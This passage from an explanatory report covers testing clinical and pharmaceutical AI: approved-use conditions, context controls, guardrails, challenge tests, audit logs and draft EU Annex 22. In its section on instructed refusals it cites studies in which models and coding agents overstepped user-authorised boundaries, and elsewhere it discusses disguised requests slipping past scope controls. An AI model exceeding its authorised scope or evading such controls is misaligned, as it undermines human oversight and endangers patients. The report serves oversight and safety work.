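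| Model version: the tested model, instructions, search settings and safety filters | The tested configuration | The supplier's next model | The same model with one reworded instruction. Forbidden until the hospital has tested the change. |
| Role of the output: a draft with no effect until the physician has checked it against the record and signed it | The physician corrects and signs the draft | The software sends an unsigned draft to the family doctor | A pharmacist prepares medicines from the unsigned draft. Forbidden, because the draft would take effect before review. |
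| Review time: at least ten uninterrupted minutes before the patient leaves | A physician who has 15 minutes | A physician who has two minutes | An emergency interrupts the review after six minutes. Permitted only if the physician starts again with ten full minutes. |

Even a reworded instruction warrants a retest, because in Alharbi's experiment one added sentence nearly doubled the share of errors that AI reviewers caught. Arnold & Porter list prompts, retrieval strategies and guardrails among the components whose changes can alter a device, so recording only the model's version is not enough. If the change is minor, the hospital can keep the retest small.

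The condition on users also matters for safety because, according to Applied Clinical Trials, patients may be less able than clinicians to recognise errors. The hospital therefore could not extend its approval to a version that patients use by themselves.

The minimum review time should match the time physicians had in the test. A hospital that wants a shorter minimum can repeat the test with less time and see whether physicians catch fewer errors.

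Software can check conditions such as the patient's age, the user's login, the model version and how long a review took. It can't check how carefully the physician read, so the hospital still needs to test that with planted errors.

### Checking the wording

Before approving the system, the hospital can give two members of staff the written conditions and a set of new cases, and ask them to classify each case separately. The cases should include about as many forbidden uses as permitted ones. If both people call 90% of the cases permitted, they will agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

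kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, the two people agree on 85% of cases, but kappa is only 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If both people called half of the cases permitted, the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Each disagreement points to wording that the hospital should clarify. The hospital can later reuse the forbidden cases to test whether its context controls block them.

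Each added condition also makes a breach more likely. If each of the eight conditions held in 99% of uses, independently of the others, about 8% of uses would still break at least one. Very narrow conditions could make the system useless or tempt staff to work around them, so the hospital should drop any condition that affects neither the model's errors nor the reviewer's ability to catch them.

Widening a condition requires new evidence. If the hospital wants to add notes in Spanish, it should plant errors in drafts based on those notes and test whether the reviewing physicians catch them, since some may not be able to read Spanish.

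## Testing whether out-of-context use is blocked or noticed

Writing down the conditions for a system's approved use doesn't prevent people from using it outside them. In the fainting case, the company had approved its system only for typed messages, but the software accepted the scanned letter. An organisation needs context controls, and it needs to test them as carefully as it tests its reviewers, because a control can let forbidden requests through or block legitimate ones.

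### What each control can recognise

The table applies six common controls to the invented hospital system that drafts discharge summaries.

| Control | Can recognise | Cannot recognise |
|---|---|---|
| User permissions | An account whose owner has not passed the hospital's test | A student using a qualified physician's login |
| Restricted entry point | Which patient's chart is open | What the physician types into the request box |
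| Input check | A scanned letter, a note in Spanish, a patient aged 16 | A typed note containing text that software extracted from a scan |
| Refusal of unapproved tasks | A plain request for a new insulin dose | The same request worded as part of a summary |
| Fixed model version | A model that differs from the approved one | A change in which notes the software sends to the model |
| Block on release without review | An unsigned draft | A signature from someone who read nothing, or text copied from the draft into an email |

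Duke University's health system uses several of these controls for Scout, an AI system that searches and summarises patient records. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians open Scout from a patient's chart after taking a course of about 11 minutes. Each task covers one patient, and Scout keeps no memory of earlier tasks. Security testers tried to extract one patient's data while working on another and failed. They found other weaknesses, which Duke fixed before the wider launch, including an access group that had grown beyond 500 users, too many for the existing method of periodically checking who should still be in it.

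None of this limits what clinicians ask. Duke does not intend Scout to diagnose or recommend treatment, but users write requests in their own words, and they wrote 46,485 different ones in 11 months.

Input checks work best on facts that software can look up. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* describes a system that drafts directions for taking a medicine. It stops before drafting if the prescription lacks essential details or gives conflicting ones. Such a check cannot detect that a complete, consistent prescription is for the wrong patient.

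### Telling a model what to refuse

The simplest way to restrict a model's tasks is to write the restriction into its instructions. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 and Llama 3. The researchers told each model to support clinicians' judgement without directing it, and not to give specific diagnoses or treatments, especially in emergencies. Both models complied in their final answers to questions about preventive care. When the researchers described an emergency, such as a stroke or an overdose, all of GPT-4's responses and 52% of Llama 3's broke the rule.

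The advice was clinically appropriate every time, so an accuracy test would have found nothing wrong, even though the models were performing a task their instructions prohibited.

Those models are old, and each percentage comes from only 25 responses. Newer systems can follow a clear boundary much better. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested three AI programming agents on 128 tasks each. The agents made changes the user had not authorised in 13, 54 and 24 tasks respectively. None did so when the researchers added a statement of what each task allowed. The permission checker still blocked up to 6% of legitimate actions.

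That experiment concerned agents that overstep a request, but a hospital also has to deal with staff who request something forbidden and with tasks that seem impossible to finish within the rules. In *ScopeBench* (2026), eight models doing security work crossed the user's boundaries in an estimated 13 to 66% of runs when there was no other way to reach the goal. Written instructions are useful, but a hospital should not rely on them alone for tasks that could injure someone.

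### Three guardrails for Japanese safety reports

Hakim and colleagues built three automatic checks, or guardrails, for a system that translates Japanese side effect reports into English. They fine-tuned a model on 131,037 reports in four languages from the drug company GSK. The translations were poor by current standards, so the guardrails had many errors to catch. Experts judged only 35% of 210 translated cases clinically accurate, and 60% contained a wrong drug name or other wrong information about a drug.

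**Unsuitable documents.** This guardrail is meant to keep the model from translating documents that are not side effect reports. The software converts each document into a list of numbers representing its content, then measures how far that list is from those of the most similar reports in the training data. A large distance means the document is unusual. The researchers compared 80 texts from the training and validation data with 25 unsuitable ones: 14 Japanese Wikipedia articles, seven fake case reports, two unrelated Japanese texts and two texts in other languages.

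The area under the curve was 0.80, so a randomly chosen unsuitable document had an 80% chance of being scored as more unusual than a randomly chosen genuine report. With only 25 unsuitable documents, the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.7 and 0.9. The company would still have to choose a cut-off and measure how many genuine reports it would block. A Wikipedia article is also an easy case. A scanned hospital letter about a real reaction would probably score as normal, even if the company had approved the system only for typed messages.

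The second guardrail searches the source and the translation for drug names, using GSK's drug dictionary, and for reactions, using MedDRA, the standard international dictionary of medical terms. It flags any term that appears in one text without a match in the other. In a random sample of 20 of the 210 cases, it caught every drug name the model invented.

This guardrail is the most useful of the three because it applies an exact rule to a dangerous error. However, it missed misspelled drug names when the correct spelling appeared elsewhere in the same translation. It would also miss a translation that names both drugs correctly but attributes the reaction to the wrong one, since both names would have a match. Matching worked less well for reactions, perhaps because people often describe them in ordinary words. Many reaction terms had no match even in human translations, so a company that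 stopped every mismatch would delay many sound reports.

**Word-level uncertainty.** A language model gives each possible next word, or part of a word, a probability. The third guardrail measures how widely the model spreads those probabilities, using a quantity called entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p* × log₂(*p*)

If the model gives two words a 50% chance each, the entropy is 1. If it gives one word 99% and another 1%, the entropy is 0.08. The software highlights the words with the highest entropy for a reviewer to check.

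Clinically accurate translations had higher average uncertainty scores than inaccurate ones, the reverse of what a warning signal should show, and the difference was statistically significant. Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model may have been overconfident where it was most likely to be wrong, and they still see the scores as a useful signal. That seems too generous, because a reviewer who concentrated on the most uncertain cases would have been looking at the better translations. The highlighting also marks the most uncertain tenth of each text, so a perfect translation has the same share highlighted as a terrible one. The researchers did not measure how often the highlighted words were wrong, which a reviewer would need to know.

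### What later guardrails add

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy, a newer method by Farquhar and colleagues that measures uncertainty by comparing whole answers. The software asks the model the same question several times, groups answers that mean the same thing, and measures how much the answers vary across groups. This detected errors more reliably than word-level confidence, but it cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time. It also does not show whether the organisation has approved the system for that question.

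*Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026) tested five fixed checks on the output of clinical AI. The checks cover format, completeness, tool use, consistency and whether the output exceeds the system's authority. If an output fails and the system cannot repair it, the user sees a message to consult a clinician. In 2,935 scenarios based on real hospital visits, 24.9% of outputs from one large open model broke a rule when the checks were off. No rule-breaking output reached the user when they were on.

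An emergency physician then reviewed 50 of these cases without knowing what the checks had decided. Of the 30 outputs that had passed, five were potentially harmful, including two that were potentially catastrophic. The problems included a misread laboratory result and an unsuitable drug, which the checks were not designed to find. None of the 20 intercepted outputs was harmful, but all lacked critical information because the user had received only the message. This was one physician's judgement of a small sample, and the true share of harmful outputs among those that passed could be from 7% to 34%. Even at 7%, a record of no rule violations would be a poor reason to reduce human review.

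There is still little evidence from drug safety itself. The systematic review *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* found only six studies in a category that covers guardrails, documentation support and other infrastructure.

### Building a challenge test

A challenge test sends the system a set of permitted, forbidden and borderline requests and records how it handles each. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) is a useful template. It gave AI models instructions for 21 narrow jobs, then tested whether they accepted questthat belonged to the job and refused those that did not. Some of the forbidden questions were plainly off-topic, and others were disguised to look like part of the job. The table shows results in English for four of the models.

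| Model | Permitted questions accepted | Plainly off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Lei and colleagues combine the three rates into one score, which is 78 for Qwen-3 and 80 for Mistral, although the two models behave very differently. Qwen-3 accepts nearly every permitted question but also answers most disguised out-of-scope questions, while Mistral refuses more than a quarter of permitted questions. A hospital should keep the rates separate, because Qwen-3 would expose it to misuse and staff would stop using Mistral.

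The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The test also leaves out requests that fall just outside the approved task, which cause the most trouble in practice. Physicians are much more likely to make these requests than to ask the test's plainly off-topic questions, which came from a general knowledge exam. The permitted questions were also clear cases, since three people had all agreed that they were permitted.

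For the discharge system, testers might write these requests:

- Permitted: "List the insulin doses this patient received on the ward."
- Forbidden: "Suggest an insulin dose for this patient at home."
- Borderline: "State the insulin dose this patient should take at home."

Whether the borderline request is acceptable depends on the record. The system can repeat a dose that a specialist has written down, but if nobody has written one, it should leave the dose blank and flag the gap. Testers should therefore send this request with both kinds of record. They also need to score borderline requests separately, because an average over all requests would depend on how many hard ones they included. They should score these requests against the decisions the hospital made when it wrote its conditions.

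The test should run through the real screens, with test accounts and invented patients, so that every control can take effect. Requests sent straight to the model bypass the permissions and input checks. Each request needs several attempts because the same request can produce different responses. The hospital should decide in advance whether a single failure counts, and it should count if the hospital is concerned about injuries.

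As with planted errors, testers need 59 independent forbidden requests, all of them blocked, to show that the controls block more than 95%. Fifty-nine rewordings of the insulin question would not be enough, since one gap in the controls could let them all through. To measure a false block rate of about 10% to within three percentage points, testers need nearly 400 permitted requests. These should come from real use where possible, because testers tend to write tidier requests than tired physicians do.

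Some forbidden requests will get through, so the test has to continue into the review. Testers can give reviewers drafts based on scanned letters and see whether they stop them. Some of the drafts should be correct, so that reviewers can't rely on finding an error. A reviewer who fixes an error but doesn't report the scan protects one patient, but the next scan will enter the system in the same way. If the controls block 95% of forbidden requests and reviewers notice 40% of the rest, 3% of forbidden requests go unnoticed. The 40% should be measured on requests that passed the controls, since those may be the ones that look most normal.

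### When most blocked requests are legitimate

Suppose a control lets through 5% of forbidden requests and blocks 10% of permitted ones. In a challenge test with equal numbers of each, about nine in ten of its blocks would be correct. In real use, forbidden requests are usually much rarer. If 50 of 1,000 requests are forbidden:

- The control blocks 95% of the 50 forbidden requests, or about 47.
- It also blocks 10% of the 950 permitted requests, or 95.
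- Of about 142 blocked requests, 95 were legitimate.

Two thirds of the blocks are therefore mistakes. If only ten of the 1,000 requests were forbidden, the share would rise to 91%.

In a real example from another field, *HALLMARK* (2026) tested AI tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. If 2% of references were invented, about 24 of every 25 references GPT-5.1 flagged would be genuine. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected fewer invented references, but its flags would be right more than twice as often because it raised far fewer false alarms.

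A physician whose legitimate requests keep getting blocked learns that the warning is usually wrong. She may reword a request until it passes, borrow a colleague's login, or paste the patient's notes into a public chatbot. If staff took one in ten of the 95 wrongly blocked requests to a public chatbot, about nine or ten would bypass the approved system and its reviewers. That is around four times the two or three forbidden requests that the control let through.

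A slightly more lenient control can therefore be safer. If it let through 10% of forbidden requests instead of 5%, but blocked only 2% of permitted ones, five forbidden requests would pass and wrongly blocked requests would fall from 95 to 19. For a task that could kill someone, the hospital might still prefer the stricter version. The hospital could also set the control to block dangerous tasks outright and ask for a reason in doubtful cases, so the physician can continue and an auditor can check the reason later.

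*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends testing AI judges in "silent mode", where they assess real cases without affecting care. A hospital can test a context control in the same way. For a few weeks, the software records which requests it would have blocked but lets every request proceed under the existing safeguards. Staff then check a sample of the requests it would have blocked and a sample of those it would have allowed. This measures how often the control would wrongly block real requests, before anyone has a reason to work around it.

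Somebody needs to keep reading the blocked requests after launch. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes controls for AI agents, suggests that legitimate requests outside the permitted list may mean the list is too narrow. For example, if physicians keep asking for summaries of Spanish notes, the hospital could run the necessary tests before approving that use.

### Finding out-of-context use afterwards

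An audit of past use depends on what the software recorded. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) points out that the audit logs of health record systems do not capture the use of AI models, and proposes a standard record of every use. For the discharge system, an auditor would need the user and their role, the patient's age and ward, the type of input, the request, the model version, the draft, and the name of the person who approved it. The team that runs the system should not have access to the log. Duke sends Scout's requests and responses to a separate log for this reason.

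Even good logs can be incomplete. Two extracts of Scout's records, prepared at different stages and for different purposes, showed 2,635 and 2,534 users over the same period. An auditor who relied on the smaller one would have missed about 4% of users.

Reading every request is rarely possible. Yeh and colleagues used a random sample of 500 requests to Scout to develop categories, with a physician leading the work. An AI model then sorted every distinct request by its purpose, the operation requested and the form of the output. They wanted to describe how people used Scout, but a hospital could adapt the method to look for unapproved tasks. It would have to check the AI's sorting against human judgement. It would also have to keep the patient's details with each request, because "Summarise this admission" is permitted for a 70-year-old on a general ward but forbidden for a 16-year-old.

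If an auditor reads 300 randomly chosen requests and finds no breach, the true rate is probably below 1% (at 95% confidence). Reading the most suspicious requests will uncover more breaches for the same effort but cannot show how common they are, so an audit needs both kinds of sample. It should also sample by user. A fifth of Scout's users accounted for 59% of its tasks, so a sample of tasks would mostly show how the heaviest users behave.

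Changes in the input can reveal a problem that no single request would. Suppose the discharge system receives 500 requests a week, and about ten concern patients who have recently had surgery. A surgical ward without approval then starts using the system for five patients a week. The total rises from about ten to about 15, but chance alone would produce a total that high roughly one week in 12. Sorting the same records by ward would reveal five requests from a ward that should have none. Sorting requests by site would likewise reveal a factory using a deviation classifier approved only for another plant.

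Comparisons between users need more caution. If a hospital flags anyone whose pattern of use would occur by chance only 1% of the time, it will flag about 26 of 2,635 users even if nobody has done anything wrong. Some unusual patterns also have innocent explanations. For example, Duke's wider launch did not include registered nurses, but nurses appear in Scout's logs because some had gained access during earlier trials. An unusual pattern is therefore a good reason to read a user's requests, but it isn't enough to accuse them of misuse.

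Change control means nobody alters an approved system until someone has assessed the change and, where necessary, tested it. *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP*, a Pharmaceutical Online interview on AI in regulated drug development and manufacturing, reports that companies need a register of approved model versions. Software can compare the version in each log entry with that register and raise an alarm if it doesn't match.

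This alarm would not have caught a change that Duke made to Scout's search settings. Between May and July 2026, Duke phased out the option to search a patient's entire record and replaced it with a two-year window. This could change what a summary leaves out even if the model stays the same. A hospital that had tested its reviewers on summaries of whole records would need to check whether they notice when a summary omits an important event from three years ago. Rerunning a fixed set of requests every week can help find unannounced changes, provided each request runs several times so that ordinary variation isn't mistaken for a new version.

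### Chatbots outside the approved system

If a physician pastes a patient's notes into a public chatbot on her phone, the approved system has no record of it. The best available figures on such use come from a December 2025 survey of 518 US health professionals. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* reports that 17% said they had used an AI tool their organisation had not authorised. The figure was 15% among doctors and 19% among administrators. One in ten of all respondents had used such a tool for direct patient care. BenefitsPRO's *Unsanctioned AI tool usage surges in health care amid staff burnout* (2026) reports that another 40% had come across an unauthorised tool at work without using it.

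Wolters Kluwer (2026), which published the survey, sells AI tools to hospitals and so benefits if they worry about unapproved ones. The company says staff want speed and may take risks when they have no approved option. HMP Global Learning Network adds that some respondents found the unapproved tools more capable. Both explanations fit the concern that a control that often blocks permitted uses will push staff to unapproved tools, but the survey did not test this.

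Another survey, by Black Book Market Research, produced a much higher figure. Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes ‘mainstream’ in healthcare* reports that 58% of 136 front-line staff had used generic AI tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot for work in the previous month, and 39% did so at least weekly. Their uses included patient letters, portal messages and summaries of clinical information. The two results are not directly comparable because some employers approve Copilot, so generic use is not always unapproved use. The sample is also small. However, people may hesitate to admit to breaking a rule, so the 17% could be too low.

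Some staff may not know which tools are allowed. In Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, only 51% of respondents aware of AI policies at work knew of one listing approved and unapproved tools. A clear list is an easy improvement, and without one an organisation can hardly interpret its own survey.

These surveys cover US health care and give no separate figures for drug safety officers or quality staff in medicines factories, so a drug company would have to investigate its own workplace. Records of internet traffic can show visits to chatbot websites from work computers, but not from personal phones. Falling use of the approved system is a weaker clue. Only 46% of the Scout users whom Duke could follow for six months used it in the sixth month. The logs cannot show whether the others went back to reading charts themselves, no longer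 needed Scout or switched to a chatbot.

An anonymous survey can protect staff further with a method called randomised response. Each person privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes", and those who get tails truthfully answer whether they have used an unapproved chatbot for work in the past month. No individual "yes" is an admission. If the true share of users is *u*, the expected share of "yes" answers is

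0.5 + 0.5 × *u*

If 60% answer "yes", about 20% have used one. The coin adds so much noise that the margin of error with 400 replies is nearly ten percentage points either way, so the method suits a large company better than a small department.

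## Pharmaceutical quality work: approving documents and classifying deviations

In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), criticising a drug manufacturer for relying on AI-written documents that nobody had adequately reviewed. The company, in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic products, including ones for shingles and genital herpes. Its owner had told investigators that she used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and master production records, which are the instructions staff follow for every batch.

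The FDA told the owner that failing to review the documents for accuracy and compliance violated 21 CFR 211.22(c), which requires a manufacturer's quality unit to approve or reject such documents. The company had also sold its products without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product that meets its specification. According to the FDA's letter, the owner said she had not known that the law required validation because the AI agent never told her.

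This was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI*. The law firm Morgan Lewis writes in *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) that earlier letters concerned whether an AI product was a medical device, and that this was the first about a company that used AI to comply with the rules.

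### What a review would have needed to catch

The Purolea case is evidence that review was missing, so it doesn't show how many errors a reviewer would have caught. The company also had serious problems besides AI, including insects and leaves that investigators found in the plant and products released without being tested for microbes. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes a lawyer, Kalie Richardson, who thinks the FDA doesn't object to drafting documents with AI. In her view, the problem was that nobody had reviewed them and nobody at the company knew enough to recognise a mistake. She calls the documents "completely inaccurate", but the FDA's letter doesn't identify particular errors in them.

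If the company resumes production, the FDA wants an authorised member of its quality unit to review and clear all AI output. That would help only if the reviewer knew what the documents should contain, because an owner who had never heard of process validation could have read every page carefully and still approved the documents.

This is a harder kind of omission than the missing hospital stay in the fainting case. A drug safety officer can find the stay by reading the hospital letter, but a person who reviews a new procedure may have no source document to compare it with. The evidence of a mistake may be in a regulation, the product's licence or an older version of the procedure. A company could test its reviewers with drafts such as these:

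- A cleaning procedure without the step that checks for residue. The previous version includes it.
- A specification that allows 5% of an impurity instead of 0.5%. The licence gives the correct limit.
- A plan for launching a new product that omits process validation. Only the regulations, or a reviewer who knows them, can reveal the gap.

Reviewers should have the same reference documents in the test as at work. But the test covers only documents that somebody asked the AI to write. If nobody requests a validation plan, for example, reviewers have no draft to check. Someone who knows the rules therefore also has to list the documents the factory needs.

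### A deviation classifier at the wrong site

In a European case, people reviewed every output of an AI tool, but errors still got through. Sachin Bhandari, a consultant, describes the case in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online, November 2026). A drug company had built the tool to classify deviations. It read the description of an incident, asked the person reporting it a few questions, and proposed a risk rating and the content for a plan to correct the problem and prevent a recurrence. The quality team then approved each rating.

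During a periodic review, Bhandari and the client compared the model's ratings by site. At one site, the model had rated every deviation medium or low, although some should have been high. It had been trained on data from a factory that makes sterile products, whereas this site did packaging. When the model did not find words such as "sterile", it rated the deviation low, or medium at most.

Suppose a packaging line puts 10 mg tablets into a few cartons labelled 5 mg. Patients could take twice their dose, but the deviation report would not mention sterility, so a tool like this might propose "medium". Nothing on the approver's screen would contradict that rating. Many deviations are medium, and the rating sounds cautious, so the approver could not tell from this one case that the tool never proposes a higher rating.

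This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, so it shows how a workflow can fail but not how often. It also doesn't explain why the approvers agreed. They may have deferred to the tool, or they may have rated similar deviations too low even before they had it. Comparing their ratings with those of staff who rate the same deviations without the tool would show which.

Comparing sites also takes time to reveal ratings that are too low. If 10% of a site's deviations are normally high risk, a run of 29 without a high rating would occur by chance about 5% of the time. If only 3% are normally high risk, it takes a run of 99 to be equally unlikely, which could mean many months of wrong ratings at a site with few deviations. The company would then have to reopen the deviations it had rated too low, and some of the affected medicine might already be with patients.

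Stopping the site from using the tool would have been quicker. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data it was not trained on. Software could enforce this with a list of approved sites. The company would still need to test approvers on high-risk packaging deviations rated "medium", since good results on deviations from the sterile site would be weak evidence of how approvers handle packaging deviations.

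### What draft Annex 22 requires

Bhandari uses the case to explain the draft AI annex to the European GMP guide. European regulators drafted it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines inspectorates, which also published the text as its own *Annex 22*. The draft covers machine learning models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The table shows how the clauses most relevant to reviewers and approved use apply to the deviation tool.

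| Clause | Requirement in the draft | For the deviation tool |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Intended use | Describe the task and all common and rare variations in the input. A process expert is responsible for the description, and the company approves it before testing. | Name the approved sites and the deviations that occur at each. |
| 3.2 Subgroups | Where applicable, divide the input into groups, for example by site, equipment or severity of defect. | Treat packaging deviations as a separate group. |
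| 3.3 Human-in-the-loop | If a person makes the decision and the company has tested the model less, describe that person's responsibility and monitor their training and performance. | Measure how often approvers correct a wrong rating. |
| 4.3 No decrease | Set acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. | Find out how often staff rated deviations too low before they had the tool. |
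| 9.2 Threshold | Set a confidence threshold, and consider marking very uncertain cases "undecided". | Send unfamiliar deviations to a person without a proposed rating. |
| 10.1 Change control | Assess any change to the model, the system or the process, and justify any decision not to retest. | Assess each new site before it starts using the tool. |
| 10.4 Input monitoring | Check regularly that the input still fits the intended use. | Count deviations by site. |
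| 10.5 Human review | If the company has tested the model less, keep records of the human review. This may mean reviewing every output. | Store both the proposed and the approved rating. |

Clauses 3.2 and 4.3 work best together. Suppose a test contains 100 high-risk deviations, 90 from the sterile site and ten from packaging. Staff without the tool rate 86 of them correctly. The tool rates 88 correctly, all from the sterile site, so it would satisfy clause 4.3 on average despite getting every packaging deviation wrong. The draft would let the company set separate criteria for packaging, and it requires enough test cases in each subgroup for a reliable result, which would mean more than ten from packaging.

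Drapeau (2026), a consultant who advises drug companies on AI and staff qualification, writes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate. A company could estimate how often its staff rate deviations too low by having experts reclassify a random sample of old deviations without seeing the original ratings. The comparison between staff and the tool also has to match how the company will use the tool. If an approver makes the final decision, the tool and approver together should do at least as well as staff did without the tool.

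Clause 9.2 might not have helped at the packaging site, because a model that treats the absence of "sterile" as a sign of low risk could give its wrong answer with high confidence. Drapeau similarly objects that the probability a language model gives to its next word does not measure whether the statement is true. In the translation study by Hakim and colleagues, the accurate translations had the higher uncertainty scores, which supports his objection.

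### Testing the model less and the reviewer more

Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 apply "where the effort to test such model has been diminished". In Bhandari's reading, a company may test the model less if it treats the reviewer as a documented part of the process and monitors that person "like any other manual process". He considers the requirements for the reviewer harder to meet, because most teams have more experience testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

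Testing the reviewers as well as the model can save a lot of work. If 59 model outputs contain no serious error, the model's error rate is probably below 5%. If reviewers then catch and correct all 149 planted errors, they probably miss less than 2% of errors. Together, these results show with at least 90% confidence that the rate of released errors is below 0.1% (5% × 2%). Showing this with 90% confidence by testing only the model would take about 2,300 outputs without a serious error.

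The calculation assumes that the planted errors resemble the model's real ones and that reviewers are as careful at work as in the test. Testing reviewers at the packaging site with 149 planted errors from sterile manufacturing would have falsely reassured the company.

The wording could also lead a company that has tested its model thoroughly to conclude that it does not have to monitor its reviewers at all. But reviewers may become less watchful as a model's errors become rarer, so they still need monitoring when the model is well tested.

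The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) objected to clause 10.5 for a different reason. In its comments on the draft, it called the clause too prescriptive and suggested that automated monitoring could flag unusual results, so that experts review outputs only when necessary. The deviation case partly supports this, because comparing many ratings exposed an error that reviewing each one had not. But a monitor that tracks trends will not detect a single wrong rating at an otherwise normal site. A company should test how many serious errors the flags catch before it replaces review with them.

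### Should the annex exclude generative AI?

The draft covers only models that are static, meaning they do not learn during use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. It states that generative AI and large language models should not be used in critical GMP applications. For other work, such as drafting training material, qualified staff must make sure the output suits its purpose, and the annex's principles "may be considered". If the deviation tool were a language model, the company probably could not use it under this draft, because a wrong rating can directly affect product quality.

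ISPE wants the annex to allow generative AI in critical uses when a company can justify it on the basis of risk. It argues that dividing uses into critical and non-critical is too crude because risk is a matter of degree, and it recommends a graduated scale like the FDA's. It also objects that the draft does not explain what counts as a "direct impact". Many others seem to agree that the guidance should not prohibit specific technologies outright. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports that this was one of the main themes of the consultation.

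Critics have a good case against using determinism as the dividing line. A deterministic classifier can give a dangerous deviation the same wrong rating every time. Repeatable output makes testing easier, because a model that passes a test case once will pass it again. If a language model gives a deviation the wrong rating in 5% of attempts, a single attempt has a 5% chance of revealing the problem, and ten attempts have about a 40% chance. The company therefore needs to run each case more often, which justifies larger tests but not a ban. Ulrich Köllisch, a consultant interviewed by Pharmaceutical Online, points out that manufacturers already use statistical methods to validate processes with variable results, such as visual inspection.

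Drapeau gives better reasons for caution. The draft requires test data that played no part in training, but a company cannot inspect everything an outside supplier's language model learned from. A supplier may also change the model without the company noticing, which would make change control impossible. Finally, a language model's explanation of its answer may not reflect how it reached that answer. A company could reduce the first problem by testing with its own unpublished deviation reports, provided the supplier has never had access to them. It would need a fixed model version for the second problem and reviewers who check the evidence instead of the explanation for the third.

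The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors' working group is responsible for the draft, is reconsidering its position. The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments (EMA, 2026). Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the working group, told O'Connell (2026) that the drafters would decide whether to base the rules on a model's impact and how companies can reduce the risk, instead of on whether the model is deterministic.

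The agency then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open day for experts' evidence and a closed day for the drafters. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the agency's questions to the experts, including how reliably guardrails can stop invented data, how much human oversight is still needed with guardrails in place, and whether some critical decisions are too risky for any combination of guardrails and oversight. Industry associations led all six topics, according to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), although the agency had also invited academics and regulators. The question about oversight is hard to answer without detection rates, because a guardrail and a reviewer may miss the same errors.

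There was still no final text on 4 November 2026, when Bhandari's article appeared. In February the agency had expected to publish one by the end of the year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027. The exclusion of generative AI is therefore still in draft, and the final text may omit it.

### How factories already test inspectors

The inspection of injectable drugs offers a useful precedent for the draft's phrase "like any other manual process". Manufacturers have to check every vial for visible particles, such as specks of glass or fibres, which could harm a patient. In manual inspection, a person swirls each vial and looks at it under bright light against a black and a white background.

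Inspectors do not find every particle this way. The US Pharmacopeia, which sets quality standards for medicines, puts the chance of spotting a single particle in a small vial of clear liquid at about 40% for a particle 0.1 mm wide and about 70% for one 0.15 mm wide. Manufacturers therefore measure what their inspectors can find. Annex 1 of the EU's GMP guide, on sterile products, requires inspectors to requalify at least once a year with samples from the manufacturer's library of known defects. The test must account for difficult conditions, such as fatigue and line speed.

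Julius Knapp and Harold Kushner published the classic method for measuring inspection in 1980. A manufacturer might apply it like this:

1. Assemble 250 vials, some clean and some with known defects, and number them so that inspectors cannot tell which is which.
2. Have five inspectors check the whole set ten times each, so that every vial has 50 inspections.
3. Calculate how often the inspectors rejected each vial.
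4. Put vials with a rejection rate of at least 70% in the "reject zone", those below 30% in the "accept zone" and the rest in the "grey zone".
5. Average the rejection rates of the vials in the reject zone. To replace the inspectors, a machine has to do at least as well on the same vials.

Repeated inspections matter because a single inspection of a vial yields only "accept" or "reject". Suppose inspectors would reject a vial 60% of the time in the long run, which puts it in the grey zone. After ten inspections, it has a 38% chance of being placed in the reject zone by luck. After 50, the chance is about 10%.

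Annex 1 requires automated inspection to be at least as good as manual inspection, the same principle as in clause 4.3 of the AI annex. The Knapp method provides the human baseline that Drapeau says most organisations lack for their other work. However, a machine can pass on its average rejection rate and still miss one defect more often than inspectors do. If inspectors reject three defective vials 98%, 86% and 74% of the time, their average is 86%. A machine that rejects the same vials 100%, 100% and 61% of the time averages 87% and passes.

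### Qualifying people who review AI text

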